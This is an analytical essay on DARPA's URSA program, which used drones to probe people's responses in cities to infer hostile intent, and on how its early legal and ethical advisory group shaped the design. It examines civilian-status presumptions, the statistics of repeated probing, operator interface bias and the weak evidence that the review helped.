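# Ethical, Legal and Societal Review in DARPA's URSA Program

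## The URSA program and its ethics advisers

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Department of Defense agency that funds ambitious, high-risk technology. DARPA announced the program in May 2018. It aimed to build a system of drones, ground robots, fixed sensors and software that would operate ahead of American troops in a city, detect people who might attack them, and help the troops tell those people from nearby civilians. Troops already do this job on foot, but according to DARPA's *URSA*, the program's official web page, such patrols take many people and a lot of time, and expose those people to serious risk.

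Daniels and Williams, who both worked on URSA's ethics review, stressed in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020) that the program was "not a weapons system." But the information URSA gathered could influence whether a soldier fired.

Lawyers, philosophers and military experts began advising DARPA on ethics unusually early, before it had signed a contract with any developer. Army Lt. Col. Philip Root, who ran URSA, said in Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) that the agency might previously have taken up such questions at the end of a program.

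DARPA contracts its research out, mostly to companies and universities, which it calls performers. Each program has a program manager, who typically serves two years and sometimes four. The Congressional Research Service, in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, attributed the agency's character to its limited hierarchy and to temporary managers with wide freedom to take risks. According to Crootof (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, program managers choose the problem, set the tests of success, pick the performers, decide which designs go forward and oversee the handover to military or commercial partners. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, spent that year at DARPA as a visiting scholar.

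Root held this position for URSA. By spring 2019 he was also acting deputy director of the Tactical Technology Office, the part of DARPA that housed the program. The advisers' influence therefore depended heavily on him, and there is no public evidence that they could block a design he wanted.

"Supervised autonomy" means that machines act on their own within limits while a human watches, can intervene and makes the serious decisions. Root told Defense One that URSA's machines would have more freedom when suspicion was low, and that a human would become more involved as it rose.

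While URSA was running, the people involved called the review LME, for "legal, moral and ethical." DARPA now uses ELSI, for "ethical, legal and societal implications." ELSI is the older term outside the agency and comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, whose American funders also paid for research into the social and legal consequences of genetics. In 2024, Crootof called the URSA advisers an "ELSI working group," but that label seems to date from after the program.

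### The intended operation

Root's model was the traffic control point, a military roadblock. In FCW's 2019 interview *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*, he gave the example of a van approaching one at 55 miles per hour. Soldiers have about 15 seconds to work out whether it holds explosives or children, and it looks the same from outside either way. So they put out a stop sign. If the van drives past it, they send up a flare, or fire warning shots where their rules allow. The soldiers use each signal as a probe to see how the driver responds. A van full of children might ignore several probes without becoming a target, Root said, but at some point the failures to respond add up.

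URSA was to do the same with people on foot, anywhere in a city. A drone would notice an unknown person in the street and deliver a message, such as an instruction to turn north or a warning that US forces were coming and it would be better to go indoors. It would then watch what the person did. If nothing happened, it could repeat the message or try another kind of signal, since the person might be deaf or the street noisy. Root suggested a laser dot on the ground, or a popping sound to which fighters and civilians might react differently. A human would receive the record of signals and responses, with video and location, and decide what to do next.

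Root disliked the idea that URSA was for finding targets and preferred to describe it as a way to give civilians the chance to leave before a patrol arrived. But the warning message served both purposes, because it also sorted people by how they responded.

DARPA's announcement contained a fuller example, which Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* reproduced in 2018. It runs as follows:

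1. A fixed sensor near an overseas military base detects a person crossing an intersection toward the base, away from the normal footpaths.
2. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning. The person runs into a nearby building.
3. Someone comes out of a different door at the far end. The software confirms that this is the same person and sends a second drone.
4. The second drone finds the person heading for a restricted area again. It releases a nonlethal flash-bang, a device that makes a loud noise and a bright flash, at a safe distance to get the person's attention. Then it gives a sterner warning.
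5. A third drone flies directly in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him. His gait and direction do not change.
6. URSA alerts the human supervisor and provides a summary of the observations, the warnings, the responses and the person's current location.

The human supervisor first appears at step 6. By then the machines have followed someone through a building, set off a flash-bang near him and pointed a laser at him, and the example does not mention anyone approving those steps. A year later Root told FCW that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own." DARPA may have always assumed that a supervisor would be watching from the start and left this out of the example, or it may have tightened the concept after the advisers began work, but no public document shows which explanation is right.

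DARPA told bidders it wanted new software for all this, not new aircraft or sensors. The software had to follow a person from one camera to the next, combine evidence over time and from several sources, bring in a human at the right moments, and work fast enough to be useful to soldiers on foot. It also had to infer intent from behavior, and there was little research to build on. Root said the program had behavioral psychologists and social-science models of how people respond, but very little data on how people react when a drone approaches them, because nobody had tried it. "I'm not convinced that it's going to work," he said, but he thought someone should try so that later projects could use the lessons.

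### Contracts, field tests and an unclear ending

DARPA planned URSA as a 36-month effort in two phases and offered up to $22 million for the first. It signed the Phase I contracts in December 2018 and January 2019. FCW reported their combined value as $22.6 million and listed four companies: Draper Laboratory, Scientific Systems Company, SRI International and Soar Technology (SoarTech). The program was small for DARPA, whose budget was about $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

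Phase I was to last 18 months. The companies would experiment in simulation, in augmented reality and in the field, and each would finish with a demonstration, after which Root expected to keep about two of them. DARPA kept only SoarTech's team, according to an announcement by Kitware, a computer-vision company that was one of SoarTech's subcontractors. That result was later cited in favor of the ethics review. The other subcontractors were the Michigan Tech Research Institute and Threat Tec. Kitware's task was to detect people in video, recognize them when they reappeared and identify what they were doing, using fixed cameras and cameras on drones and ground robots. Phase II involved much more field testing than Phase I and was scheduled to run from 2020 to spring 2022.

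According to Kitware's announcement, Phase I had three teams, but the FCW interview mentions four companies. There seems to be no public explanation for the difference. My guesses are that two of the companies worked as one team, or that one company dropped out early or had a contract for supporting work rather than a complete system.

It is also unclear how URSA ended. If the field tests kept to their schedule, they finished a few months after the original 36 months had run out. DARPA's program page still describes URSA in the present tense, while DARPA's *Integrating ELSI* (2024), the notes to a podcast episode about ethics reviews, uses the past tense (URSA "aimed to" improve the detection of hostile intent). Neither page gives results, and DARPA appears to have published no final evaluation. There is no public evidence that any military unit received the system or that another program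 took it over. The armed forces could have adopted parts of the software without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that nothing came of the work.

### The advisory group

Root told FCW that the advisers were a panel of lawyers, ethicists, philosophers and academics. Daniels and Williams described what is almost certainly the same group, and said it also included military experts and analysts. The group was based at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization that works for the US government. Holland Michel (2023) reported in *Inside the messy ethics of making war with machines* that Brian Williams, a researcher at the Institute, led the group. Williams was also task leader of the Institute's LME project on AI and autonomy, where Owen Daniels was a research associate.

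DARPA funded this research, so the advisers had some independence from the companies building URSA but less from the agency that had commissioned it. This also affects the evidence, because most of what outsiders know about the group comes from people DARPA employed or paid.

No full list of members appears to be public. Besides Williams and Daniels, the only person a source explicitly names as an URSA adviser is Paul Scharre, who then directed the technology and national security program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He told Defense One that he approved of consulting a wide range of experts early, when their concerns could still affect the technology. However, he was surprised that DARPA had chosen URSA for the experiment, because supervised autonomy seemed to him to raise few hard ethical problems. He did see a difficulty in how the system would present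 information to people.

Crootof was very probably a member as well, though no source says so directly. In the podcast interview *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), she recalled serving on "what I would now call" an ELSI working group for one DARPA program, which she did not name. She said only one performer in that program went on to the next phase, as happened in URSA. The University of Richmond School of Law's *Rebecca Crootof* lists her as a legal and ethical consultant to the Joint Advanced Warfighting Division of the Institute for Defense Analyses from 2018 to 2024. Williams and Daniels worked in the same division. In her own article on military AI, she wrote knowledgeably about URSA's advisers but did not count herself among them.

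The evidence linking two other philosophers to URSA is much weaker. Shannon French of Case Western Reserve University was an LME consultant to the Institute, according to *Dr. Shannon French*, a 2022 DARPA speaker biography. Col. David Barnes, who taught at the US Military Academy, was a senior AI ethics adviser to DARPA, according to *David M. Barnes*, a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) profile. Neither page mentions URSA, and both roles could have involved other projects.

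The date of the group's first meeting is not public either. The group met before the performers signed their contracts, the first of them in December 2018. It is less clear whether it also met before the announcement in May. This matters because by May DARPA had already described in writing the flash-bang, the laser dot and the basic idea of reading intent from people's responses. Advisers who arrived after that could still influence every design, but DARPA would already have decided to pursue the concept. Daniels and Williams wrote that the group had analyzed the system "from its inception," which could mean before or after the announcement.

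Once it was running, the group met every quarter and gave DARPA written technical guidance. Daniels and Williams explained why it worked this way. A reviewer first has to separate what a system would do under ideal conditions from what its parts can actually do. This requires knowing the system's purpose, its components and their limits, the relevant law and ethics, and how well a human would perform the same task. One review is not enough because the design keeps changing, so they compared the process to a spiral of testing, prototyping and review. They gave the example of using neural networks, software that learns from examples, to recognize human behavior in images. Developers make that choice early, for technical reasons, and its legal consequences may appear only when the system fails in the field.

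Daniels and Williams also wanted developers to keep jargon-free records dedicated to legal and ethical risk, covering what the system depended on, where it could fail and where research was missing. To produce them, developers could go through a mission in detail and mark each point where a decision passes from a machine to a person, or where the display might bias the person reading it. They offered this advice to the whole Department of Defense and did not say how much of it URSA's developers had followed. At least one of those developers, Kitware, listed the analysis of legal, moral and ethical questions among its tasks for Phase II.

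None of the quarterly guidance appears to be public. Accounts of what the group advised come from later interviews and articles, mainly by Williams and Crootof.

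## The legal and ethical questions the system raised

Telling fighters from civilians is a legal duty as well as a practical problem. URSA's manager and advisers publicly discussed how to treat a person whose status is unknown, what it means when someone ignores a drone, how much fear the drones would cause, and what to show the human who decides. Other questions below follow from the legal texts, and nobody involved in URSA seems to have raised them in public.

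### What the legal terms mean

The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I (1977), a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rules of distinction and proportionality.

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants at all times and to direct operations only against military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." Proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if commanders expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage.

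Positive identification is an operational standard, which US forces usually define as reasonable certainty that a target is lawful. The Protocol has no article specifically on it. The closest rule is in Article 57, which requires anyone planning an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military.

The concept of hostile intent comes from rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch described in *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), the American baseline, defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent force. According to the Navy guidance in *Weapons & Use of Force*, commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units against a hostile act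 or "demonstrated hostile intent." Once a competent authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members because they belong to it, without first seeing a hostile act or hostile intent.

All four terms apply to Root's example of a van speeding toward a checkpoint. Distinction concerns whether the driver is a fighter, or a civilian taking part in an attack. Positive identification concerns how sure the soldiers must be. Hostile intent concerns whether the van is about to attack them, whoever is driving. If they decide to fire, proportionality concerns the possible harm to the family in the next car.

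DARPA described URSA's purpose as "rapidly discriminating hostile intent," but it used "hostile intent" more loosely than the term is used in rules on self-defense. The system would have looked for intent in people who were streets away from any soldier and had not yet threatened anyone. Such a person could be planning an attack for the next day without posing an imminent threat, so even a correct reading of their intentions would not always have given soldiers grounds to fire in self-defense.

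### The presumption of civilian status

Soldiers often cannot tell whether someone is a civilian. Daniels and Williams wrote that international humanitarian law "dictates that unknown individuals be considered civilians." They concluded that a system that could not determine someone's status would have to check with a human operator before doing anything that might cause that person disproportionate harm. Developers would therefore have to plan for the delay between a decision and an action, and give operators enough time to review the system's decision.

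The rule Daniels and Williams cited matches Article 50 of the Protocol, under which a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. But when their article appeared in January 2020, the Defense Department held in its Law of War Manual that under customary law (the unwritten law that binds all states) "no presumption of civilian status exists." The department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage enemies to hide among civilians. Daniels and Williams were therefore describing a stricter rule than the department funding their research recognized. Their article did not represent the department's official position, and there is no public sign that the advisory group raised the matter with the department's lawyers.

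The department reversed its position on July 31, 2023, after URSA's scheduled end. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, announced the change in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023), a post on Articles of War, a law blog run from the US Military Academy. Commanders now have a legal duty to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

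Specialists disagreed about the new wording. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the Academy, objected in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the wording went further than the Protocol. The Protocol's rule applies only when there is doubt, but they thought the revised Manual made soldiers treat everyone as a civilian from the outset. In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War* (2023), Voss considered the reinterpretation significant but thought it created confusion about implementation.

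Other parts of the revision soften the presumption. Bill Boothby, who co-wrote a book assessing the Manual, described them in a post for Articles of War's series on the revision. Commanders need not meet a fixed standard of proof. They may attack despite some doubt if they have judged the available information in good faith and taken feasible steps to verify the target. They may not act on mere speculation, and Boothby took this to rule out some "signature strikes," attacks on unidentified people because their behavior resembles that of fighters.

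That limit matters for URSA, which was supposed to draw conclusions from behavior. The old Manual also ruled out attacks on speculative grounds, so under either version a soldier could not lawfully have fired because of a guess made by software. A harder problem is that information can overcome the presumption of civilian status, and URSA would have created such information. Before the drone arrives, nothing suggests that a woman standing on a corner is anything but a civilian. After the drone has spoken to her three times without effect, the supervisor has a record of three failures, although the woman has done nothing new.

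The department does not appear to have publicly revised the presumption since, but it has weakened the institutions that support it. Human Rights Watch reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit civilian harm. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that a partial restoration was possible. The written US rule is now closer to what Daniels and Williams described than it was when they wrote, but the department probably has fewer people whose job is to see that troops follow it.

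### Inferring intent from behavior

Root's example of the van makes a better case for reading intent from behavior. Drivers know what a stop sign means, and an innocent driver loses little by obeying it. The van is also heading straight for the soldiers, so it could become a threat within seconds. If the driver ignores one signal after another, that is real evidence of hostile intent, though not proof.

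The case for inferring hostile intent is much weaker when a person merely stays outdoors after a drone's warning. Root told FCW that once civilians had had every opportunity to leave, "anyone left would then have hostile intent." Taken literally, this is wrong, because standing in a street is not taking part in hostilities and doesn't threaten anyone with imminent force.

Root took most of it back in his next answers. People who stayed might have "a really good reason to be outside," he said, or might not have heard the message. He had also just acknowledged that civilians "can't all just leave." FCW condensed the interview, so some context may be missing. My best guess is that he was describing an ideal in which every civilian heard the message, understood it and could act on it.

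Going indoors also does not show whether a person is a threat, since a fighter who has worked out what the probes are for can go inside and wait. In DARPA's published example, a person who hears the first warning runs into a nearby building, as Root's message would have recommended, and the system keeps tracking him.

Innocent people who do not respond to a probe can greatly outnumber the hostile people it flags. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 of the 1,000 people in an area are hostile, and that a probe flags 95% of the hostile people and, by mistake, 5% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 5 hostile people and 50 innocent ones, so someone who fails one probe would have only about a 9% chance of being hostile. The chance is low, even though the probe is fairly accurate, because so few people in the area are hostile.

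If the drone repeats the probe and the system counts only people who fail every time, a second failure raises the chance of hostility to about 65%, provided each failure is independent of the last. But a deaf person who misses the first message will also miss the second. The right-hand column of the table assumes that 20 of the innocent people cannot understand any probe, while the other 975 still fail 5% of the time at random.

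| Probes failed in a row | Chance of hostility if all failures are independent | Chance of hostility if 20 innocent people fail every probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 6% |
| 2 | 65% | 17% |
| 3 | 97% | 18% |
| 4 | over 99% | 17% |

Repeated probing clears almost everyone else, but those 20 people stay on the list. Even if all 5 hostile people failed every probe, they would be only 5 of the 25 people left, so more probing cannot raise the figure above 20%. The figure falls slightly after the third probe because a few hostile people pass by chance.

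Root's idea of switching to another kind of signal would help in some of these cases, since a deaf person can see a laser dot. But it would not help when someone understands every message and stays to look after an injured relative. The real error rates were also unknown. Daniels and Williams noted a lack of research on how reliably AI recognizes certain kinds of human behavior in images, and said that developers often had to rely on soldiers' anecdotes to describe the places where a system would operate.

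Soldiers could not tell from a figure of 65%, even a trustworthy one, whether they were allowed to fire, because the law sets no percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observed that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold. Some military manuals are more flexible. Nasu and Watts cited Norway's, under which the acceptable degree of doubt depends partly on the consequences of not attacking. Under that approach, soldiers could need different levels of certainty to fire on a van seconds from a checkpoint and on a man standing three streets away, even if the software gave both the same score.

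### Harm from the probes themselves

Probing can also do harm even if nobody fires a shot. Root doubted that anyone could react to a drone buzzing in their face "other than with anger," and he expected no better reaction to a ground robot that crawled into someone's personal space. He said the program might be "terrorizing the population" and "could absolutely make the situation worse."

Making people angry is a problem in itself, and it can also make the system's inferences less reliable. Root said that in real interrogations, the angry suspects are often innocent people furious at being caught up in the affair. Someone having a bad day might throw a rock at the drone. If the software treats this as a sign of hostility, the probe has provoked the behavior it was supposed to detect, and a sterner probe is likely to provoke more of it.

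Root described a scale of possible harm from a spoken message up to warning shots, which he hoped would never be necessary. He wanted to begin with some grounds for suspicion, to avoid frightening people who had given none. This would reduce the number of people probed, but the early suspicion would probably have to come from cameras and software that analyze people's behavior, which is where Daniels and Williams saw the research gap. Root also said that someone had to turn the theory of harm into practice, because the developers "just want a number." It is much harder to put a number on a child's fear, or on the resentment of a neighborhood where drones question people every night, than to rank a message below a flash-bang.

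These are questions of proportionality in the ordinary sense, which is roughly the sense Daniels and Williams used when they wrote of "disproportional harm" to an individual. The legal rule of proportionality is narrower because it covers only attacks, which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary," and requires weighing the incidental harm to civilians. A loudspeaker message or a laser dot on the ground is not an act of violence, so the rule does not apply to it. Flash-bangs and warning shots are harder to classify.

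Other parts of the Protocol come closer to covering the probes. Article 57 calls for "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, and a drone patrol is a military operation. Article 51 prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. URSA's purpose was to warn and sort people, so its probes would probably not have broken that rule even if they had terrified them.

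Attacking forces also have a duty to give civilians effective warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. URSA's messages might have helped commanders do this. But such warnings are meant to protect civilians, and those who stay behind keep their civilian status.

Most of the harm that worried Root therefore falls outside the proportionality rule, and the law doesn't settle the wider moral question of how much fear soldiers may cause among people who have done nothing, in order to avoid a deadly surprise later. Root answered that the existing situation was worse, since soldiers and civilians already met without warning and with little information about each other. He did not expect URSA to be right every time, only "better than the nothing we have now." That is a reasonable standard, but the comparison has to include fear as well as accuracy, because foot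 patrols also frighten people but drones could reach many more of them.

### What the machine reports and what the human decides

Root's main safeguard was to involve a human more closely as suspicion rose. This focuses people's attention where the stakes are highest, but the machine's estimate determines when someone looks. A civilian whom the software misclassified could go through several probes before a human examined the case closely, and a fighter whom it scored as harmless might never come to a human's attention.

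US policy on autonomous weapons probably did not require even this much. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." But the directive covers weapon systems, and the 2012 text expressly excluded unarmed, unmanned platforms, so it did not apply to URSA as long as the program's drones were unarmed. The drone with the flash-bang in DARPA's example may be an exception, because the directive also covers nonlethal force.

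The answer would also have changed if the armed forces had connected URSA to a weapon. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapon systems to include weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets and point them out to a human operator. Daniels and Williams presumably had this in mind when they said that early ethics work would help with later reviews under the directive. The boundary is still unsettled. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An exemption from the directive does not remove the ethical problem. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, made the same point about autonomous systems that are not weapons in its 2019 *AI Principles*.

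Paul Scharre, one of the advisers, drew a different distinction, telling Defense One that he was less comfortable with automation that makes judgments than with automation that presents facts to people. His example was deciding whether someone is a combatant, which he said machines do badly because they lack context. DARPA's early concept seems to have relied on machines for this kind of judgment. Route Fifty reported in 2018 that the agency wanted autonomous systems to "detect and positively identify hostile agents" before troops met them. By 2019 Root was saying that a human would make that judgment.

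The distinction is useful but hard to maintain on a screen. "The man did not move after the message" is a fact, while "The man ignored the message" includes a judgment that he heard and understood it. A hostility score of 65% depends on guesses about how many fighters are in the area and whether one failed probe makes another failure more likely, even though it looks like a measurement.

Daniels and Williams warned that the display can also influence the person making the final decision. Three red marks beside a man's face could describe the same events as a note reading "three messages, no response, heavy traffic noise," but could lead that person to a different decision.

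The revised Manual treats measures against cognitive bias in identifying targets as precautions beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagreed, arguing that if commanders know that a bias leads to mistaken targets and know how to reduce it, their duty to take feasible precautions includes doing so. If he is right, a display that predictably makes civilians look hostile could be a legal problem as well as a design flaw.

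One remedy is to show the operator why the software's classification is uncertain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a German sensor maker and a research institute, describes this for software that classifies ships seen through a submarine's periscope. The software displays a warning when the operator's help is needed. In the paper's example, it cannot classify a fishing boat as military or civilian, and a colored overlay shows that it gave too much weight to the boat's harpoon. The operator can then discount the harpoon. An URSA display could similarly have shown that a person's silence was the only evidence against him.

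Such explanations take time to read, and the soldiers at Root's checkpoint have only 15 seconds. URSA was supposed to give them more time by starting earlier, and Root hoped to hand them "a folder of information" before they had to decide whether to shoot. That information might make a soldier more careful, or it might persuade him that the person in front of him had already been shown to be a threat.

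## How the review changed the design, and whether it improved it

When the advisers started work, nobody had yet made the choices that would determine whether Root's "folder of information" made soldiers more careful. The case for consulting advisers that early depends on three claims: they can say something useful before a design exists, developers will act on it, and the system will be better as a result. For URSA, the evidence is good for the first claim, fair for the second and weak for the third.

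### Advice before there is a design

Daniels and Williams acknowledged that early reviewers can describe a technology's risks only in general terms, because few technical details exist yet. By the time those details exist, developers have already made many of the important choices. Several bodies published general principles for military AI in 2019, but these help only a little, because an engineer cannot build "equitability" without knowing what it requires of a particular machine.

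Daniels and Williams proposed reviewing "early and often," starting long before Milestone A, an early decision point in the Pentagon's process for buying equipment, and continuing until troops were using the system. Each round would use whatever the developers knew by then. Even at the outset, developers can answer the questions in the Heilmeier Catechism, a list that every DARPA program proposal has to address, such as what the system is trying to do and what the risks are. Daniels and Williams called this a kind of "explainability." They meant that developers should be able to describe, even without a working neural network, the system's job in the field, the technology it depends on and the risks of depending on it.

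DARPA's published example of a person approaching a base shows how much a step-by-step walkthrough of a mission can reveal. In the third step, someone comes out of the far side of a building, and the software decides that this is the person who ran in. If the software is wrong, a stranger inherits the first person's record of a warning and a suspicious flight. A reviewer could find this weakness by reading the example, before anyone had chosen a camera, and the method of Daniels and Williams suggests what to do about it:

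- The developers mark the match as a decision that may need to pass from the machine to a human.
- They allow enough time for the operator to compare the two images before the second drone leaves.
- They enter the matching software in the separate record of ethical risks, as something the system depends on and a place where it could fail.
- They check whether the display presents the match as a fact, which could bias the operator.
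- They find out whether anyone has studied how often such software confuses people in similar clothes, and ask for research if nobody has.

Daniels and Williams modeled the separate record on the documents developers already keep to track technical risks. They also wanted everyone on a project to use the same names for the same parts, since subcontractors often do not. On a team of four organizations such as SoarTech's, one company could easily use "threat" for what another calls a "person of interest."

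Early review cannot measure how often the software makes mistakes or how soldiers use it under pressure. Root told Defense One that field trials mattered for legal and ethical as well as technical reasons, because the people running them might find that "this is different than we thought." Advisers who start early can therefore improve the requirements and the list of tests, but they cannot certify the result.

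### A research gap and the NEED program

Anyone could see without a design that data on how people react to drones was lacking. Root acknowledged this in 2019 and told FCW that he wanted the first phase to end with "real social science experiments with robotics."

In October 2020 DARPA asked for further research on the problem through a program called Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED). In the notice, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, DARPA acknowledged that software could not reliably pick out threats by watching people passively, partly because threats were too rare. That rarity is also a problem for URSA's probes. DARPA wrote that human judgment was still the most reliable method, despite people's biases and imperfect memories.

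DARPA wanted a library of "engagements," much like URSA's probes, that would not increase tension among city residents. Route Fifty (2020) reported that applicants had to propose ten. For each, they had to state the purpose, the type of vehicle, the estimated level of escalation, the responses they expected and how the vehicle would detect them. In one example, a vehicle blocks the view of someone loitering near a military installation. He may be watching the installation if he moves to where he can see again, and is probably waiting for a bus if he stays in his seat. This test is much gentler than a flash-bang, but it is ambiguous too, because people waiting for a bus often want to see whether it is coming.

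NEED clearly built on URSA. It kept the basic idea of learning from people's responses, and DARPA told applicants to develop and test their engagements in the URSA Testbed, an environment for trying out the sensors and vehicles with human decision-makers. But a different DARPA office, the Defense Sciences Office, issued the call and limited each project to $1 million.

There is no direct evidence that the ethics advisers prompted NEED. The timing is consistent with their influence, since Daniels and Williams had written nine months earlier that ethical analysis could identify missing research for officials to fund. However, Root had described the same gap to a journalist in 2019, and the program's behavioral psychologists had their own reasons to want the data. NEED therefore shows that DARPA took the gap seriously, but not who persuaded the agency to do so. No results from the studies appear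 to be public.

### What the developers changed

The main account of the advice is Crootof's 2024 symposium paper, *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*. She wrote that URSA's advisers recommended making the system more explainable and transparent, with an interface that was more intuitive and less likely to bias the operator. The developers welcomed many of these suggestions as "simply good engineering" and changed the design, giving operators more information and options than they would otherwise have had. According to Crootof, this allowed operators to use the system in ways that reduced the risk of certain accidents and better reflected their intentions.

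She did not describe the screens before and after, or say which accidents she had in mind. Kitware, the computer-vision company on SoarTech's team, was more specific about what an explanation might contain. It wrote that a user should be able to ask why the software detected an object and, if the software had drawn a conclusion from poor observations, what other conclusions would fit them.

That last question would be useful in URSA. If a display listed innocent reasons why someone might not react to a loudspeaker, the operator could check them, then switch to another signal or wait. Crootof's "more options" may have meant choices like these, though no public source confirms it.

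Crootof is a well-placed witness, but her two accounts differ slightly. In the podcast interview with Frazier and colleagues, she said the developers had reacted this way to "every single recommendation," but in the article she wrote "many." The article is probably more accurate, since people usually choose their words more carefully in writing than in conversation. She also said she learned of the developers' reaction only later, so at least part of her account is secondhand.

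It is reasonable to believe that the advice changed the design, but it is harder to tell how much, because the developers might have made some of the same improvements anyway. Kitware, for example, listed explainable and ethical AI among its specialties.

### The comparison that DARPA abandoned

Crootof said in the interview that DARPA originally planned to test whether the advice helped by splitting the program she advised into two tracks, one that used the group's ideas and one that did not. The advisers did not know this at the time. DARPA dropped the comparison because the developers kept wanting to adopt the recommendations, and nobody wanted to build the version without them. She said the performer that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all the technical targets and go on to the next phase.

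She did not name the program, but it was almost certainly URSA, because her article reports the same reaction from URSA's developers. If so, the performer in her story was SoarTech's team, the only one of three teams to reach the second phase.

The best public evidence that the review improved URSA is that the team that took the most advice won, but this evidence is weak. If the advice had no effect and the three teams were equally likely to win, that team would still have had a one-in-three chance of winning. Even if following the advice guaranteed success, the result would be only three times as likely as by chance. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the advice guaranteed success or did nothing should therefore be no more than 75% confident that it worked. If there were four competitors, as FCW's list of companies suggests, the figure would be 80%.

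Even that is too generous, because it assumes nothing else connects taking advice with winning. A strong team may have engineers to spare for improving the interface, while a team still struggling to get its software to follow a person down a street may put such changes off. The strong team would then take more advice and meet more targets, even if the advice did not help.

The choice of targets could also have affected the results. DARPA's program managers set the tests and pick the winners, and Root already believed in the review. In March 2019, about three months after the first contracts, when there was little technology to judge, he told Defense One that the review had "proven to be absolutely essential." If URSA's targets rewarded a clear display, a team that followed the advisers would have had an advantage. A clear display is an improvement, but that team's success would be weak evidence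 that the advice also helped the system recognize threats. DARPA has not published the targets or the scores.

Another risk is that people repeat this story because it turned out well. If the winning team had ignored most of the advice, supporters of ethics review at DARPA would have had less reason to mention it.

The original comparison probably would not have shown whether the advice improved the design either. With so few teams, differences in their skill could easily have hidden the effect of the advice. A better test would have put two interfaces on the same software, one designed before the advice and one after it, and assigned soldiers to them at random to judge the same recorded scenes. Suitable measures would have been sensitivity, the share of threats that people correctly identify, and specificity, the share of harmless people they correctly clear. According to the NEED notice,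 DARPA used both for the URSA Testbed, comparing the whole system with an unaided human. Comparing the two interfaces in the same way could have shown what the ethics advice added, without asking any company to build a worse product.

Crootof also said the advice caused no delay and that the program was "right on timeline." The first phase does seem to have finished on time, judging by the dates Kitware gave for the second. But a program can stay on schedule and still cost more, and Daniels and Williams expected early review to need more staff and documentation. DARPA does not appear to have published what URSA's review cost.

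### Advice without a veto

The recommendations that Crootof described did not require DARPA to give up anything. Engineers wanted a clearer interface for their own reasons, so its adoption does not show what DARPA would have done if ethics and performance had conflicted. The advisers could have recommended removing the flash-bang, limiting how often a drone could approach the same person, or never counting silence as evidence of hostility. Each might have protected civilians but caused the system to miss some attackers. No public record shows that the advisers proposed such measures or that DARPA refused them, though the unpublished quarterly guidance may contain such proposals.

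One possible reason is that there were few conflicts to find. Paul Scharre, one of the advisers, thought supervised autonomy raised few hard ethical problems. But Root himself worried about terrorizing a population, which suggests there was at least one conflict, and a better screen for the operator would not make people less afraid of the drones outside their homes.

The advisers' position may also have discouraged them from pressing hard objections. They were the people best able to recommend canceling URSA, but DARPA paid for their work and their own project depended on the program. Their host institute's dependence on government money also goes well beyond URSA. The institute manages three federally funded research and development centers, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Institute for Defense Analyses*. The advice may still have been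 honest, and the arrangement probably gave the advisers better access to the technology than outsiders would have had.

Crootof had a similar connection, as she was a visiting scholar at DARPA when she gave her account. But she is not naturally inclined to promote military technology. She joked in her article that people had called her a "skeptical, progress-hating monster," and she wrote that thinking about possible misuse "might scuttle a program." No public source describes URSA being cancelled, or nearly cancelled, for that reason.

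A university program shows how a review can have more leverage and leave better evidence. *ESR* (2021) described Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers had to complete before they could receive money from a major AI grant program. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who had dealt with the panel felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through the review again. Those answers do not prove that the projects improved, and requiring researchers to complete a review is weaker than requiring the reviewers' approval. DARPA could still provide similar evidence about URSA by releasing the reviewers' recommendations and the developers' replies, with sensitive details removed.

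The broadest objection is that a review can make a questionable project look respectable. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes "ethics-washing" as treating ethics as an asset to an organization's reputation without letting it constrain what the organization does. URSA does not fit this description neatly, because the advice apparently changed the product, but there is no public evidence that DARPA was bound to follow it. Root told Defense One in 2019 that he did not know whether the technology would work, "but we know it will be far more ethical." He could not have known that before the teams had built and tested their systems.

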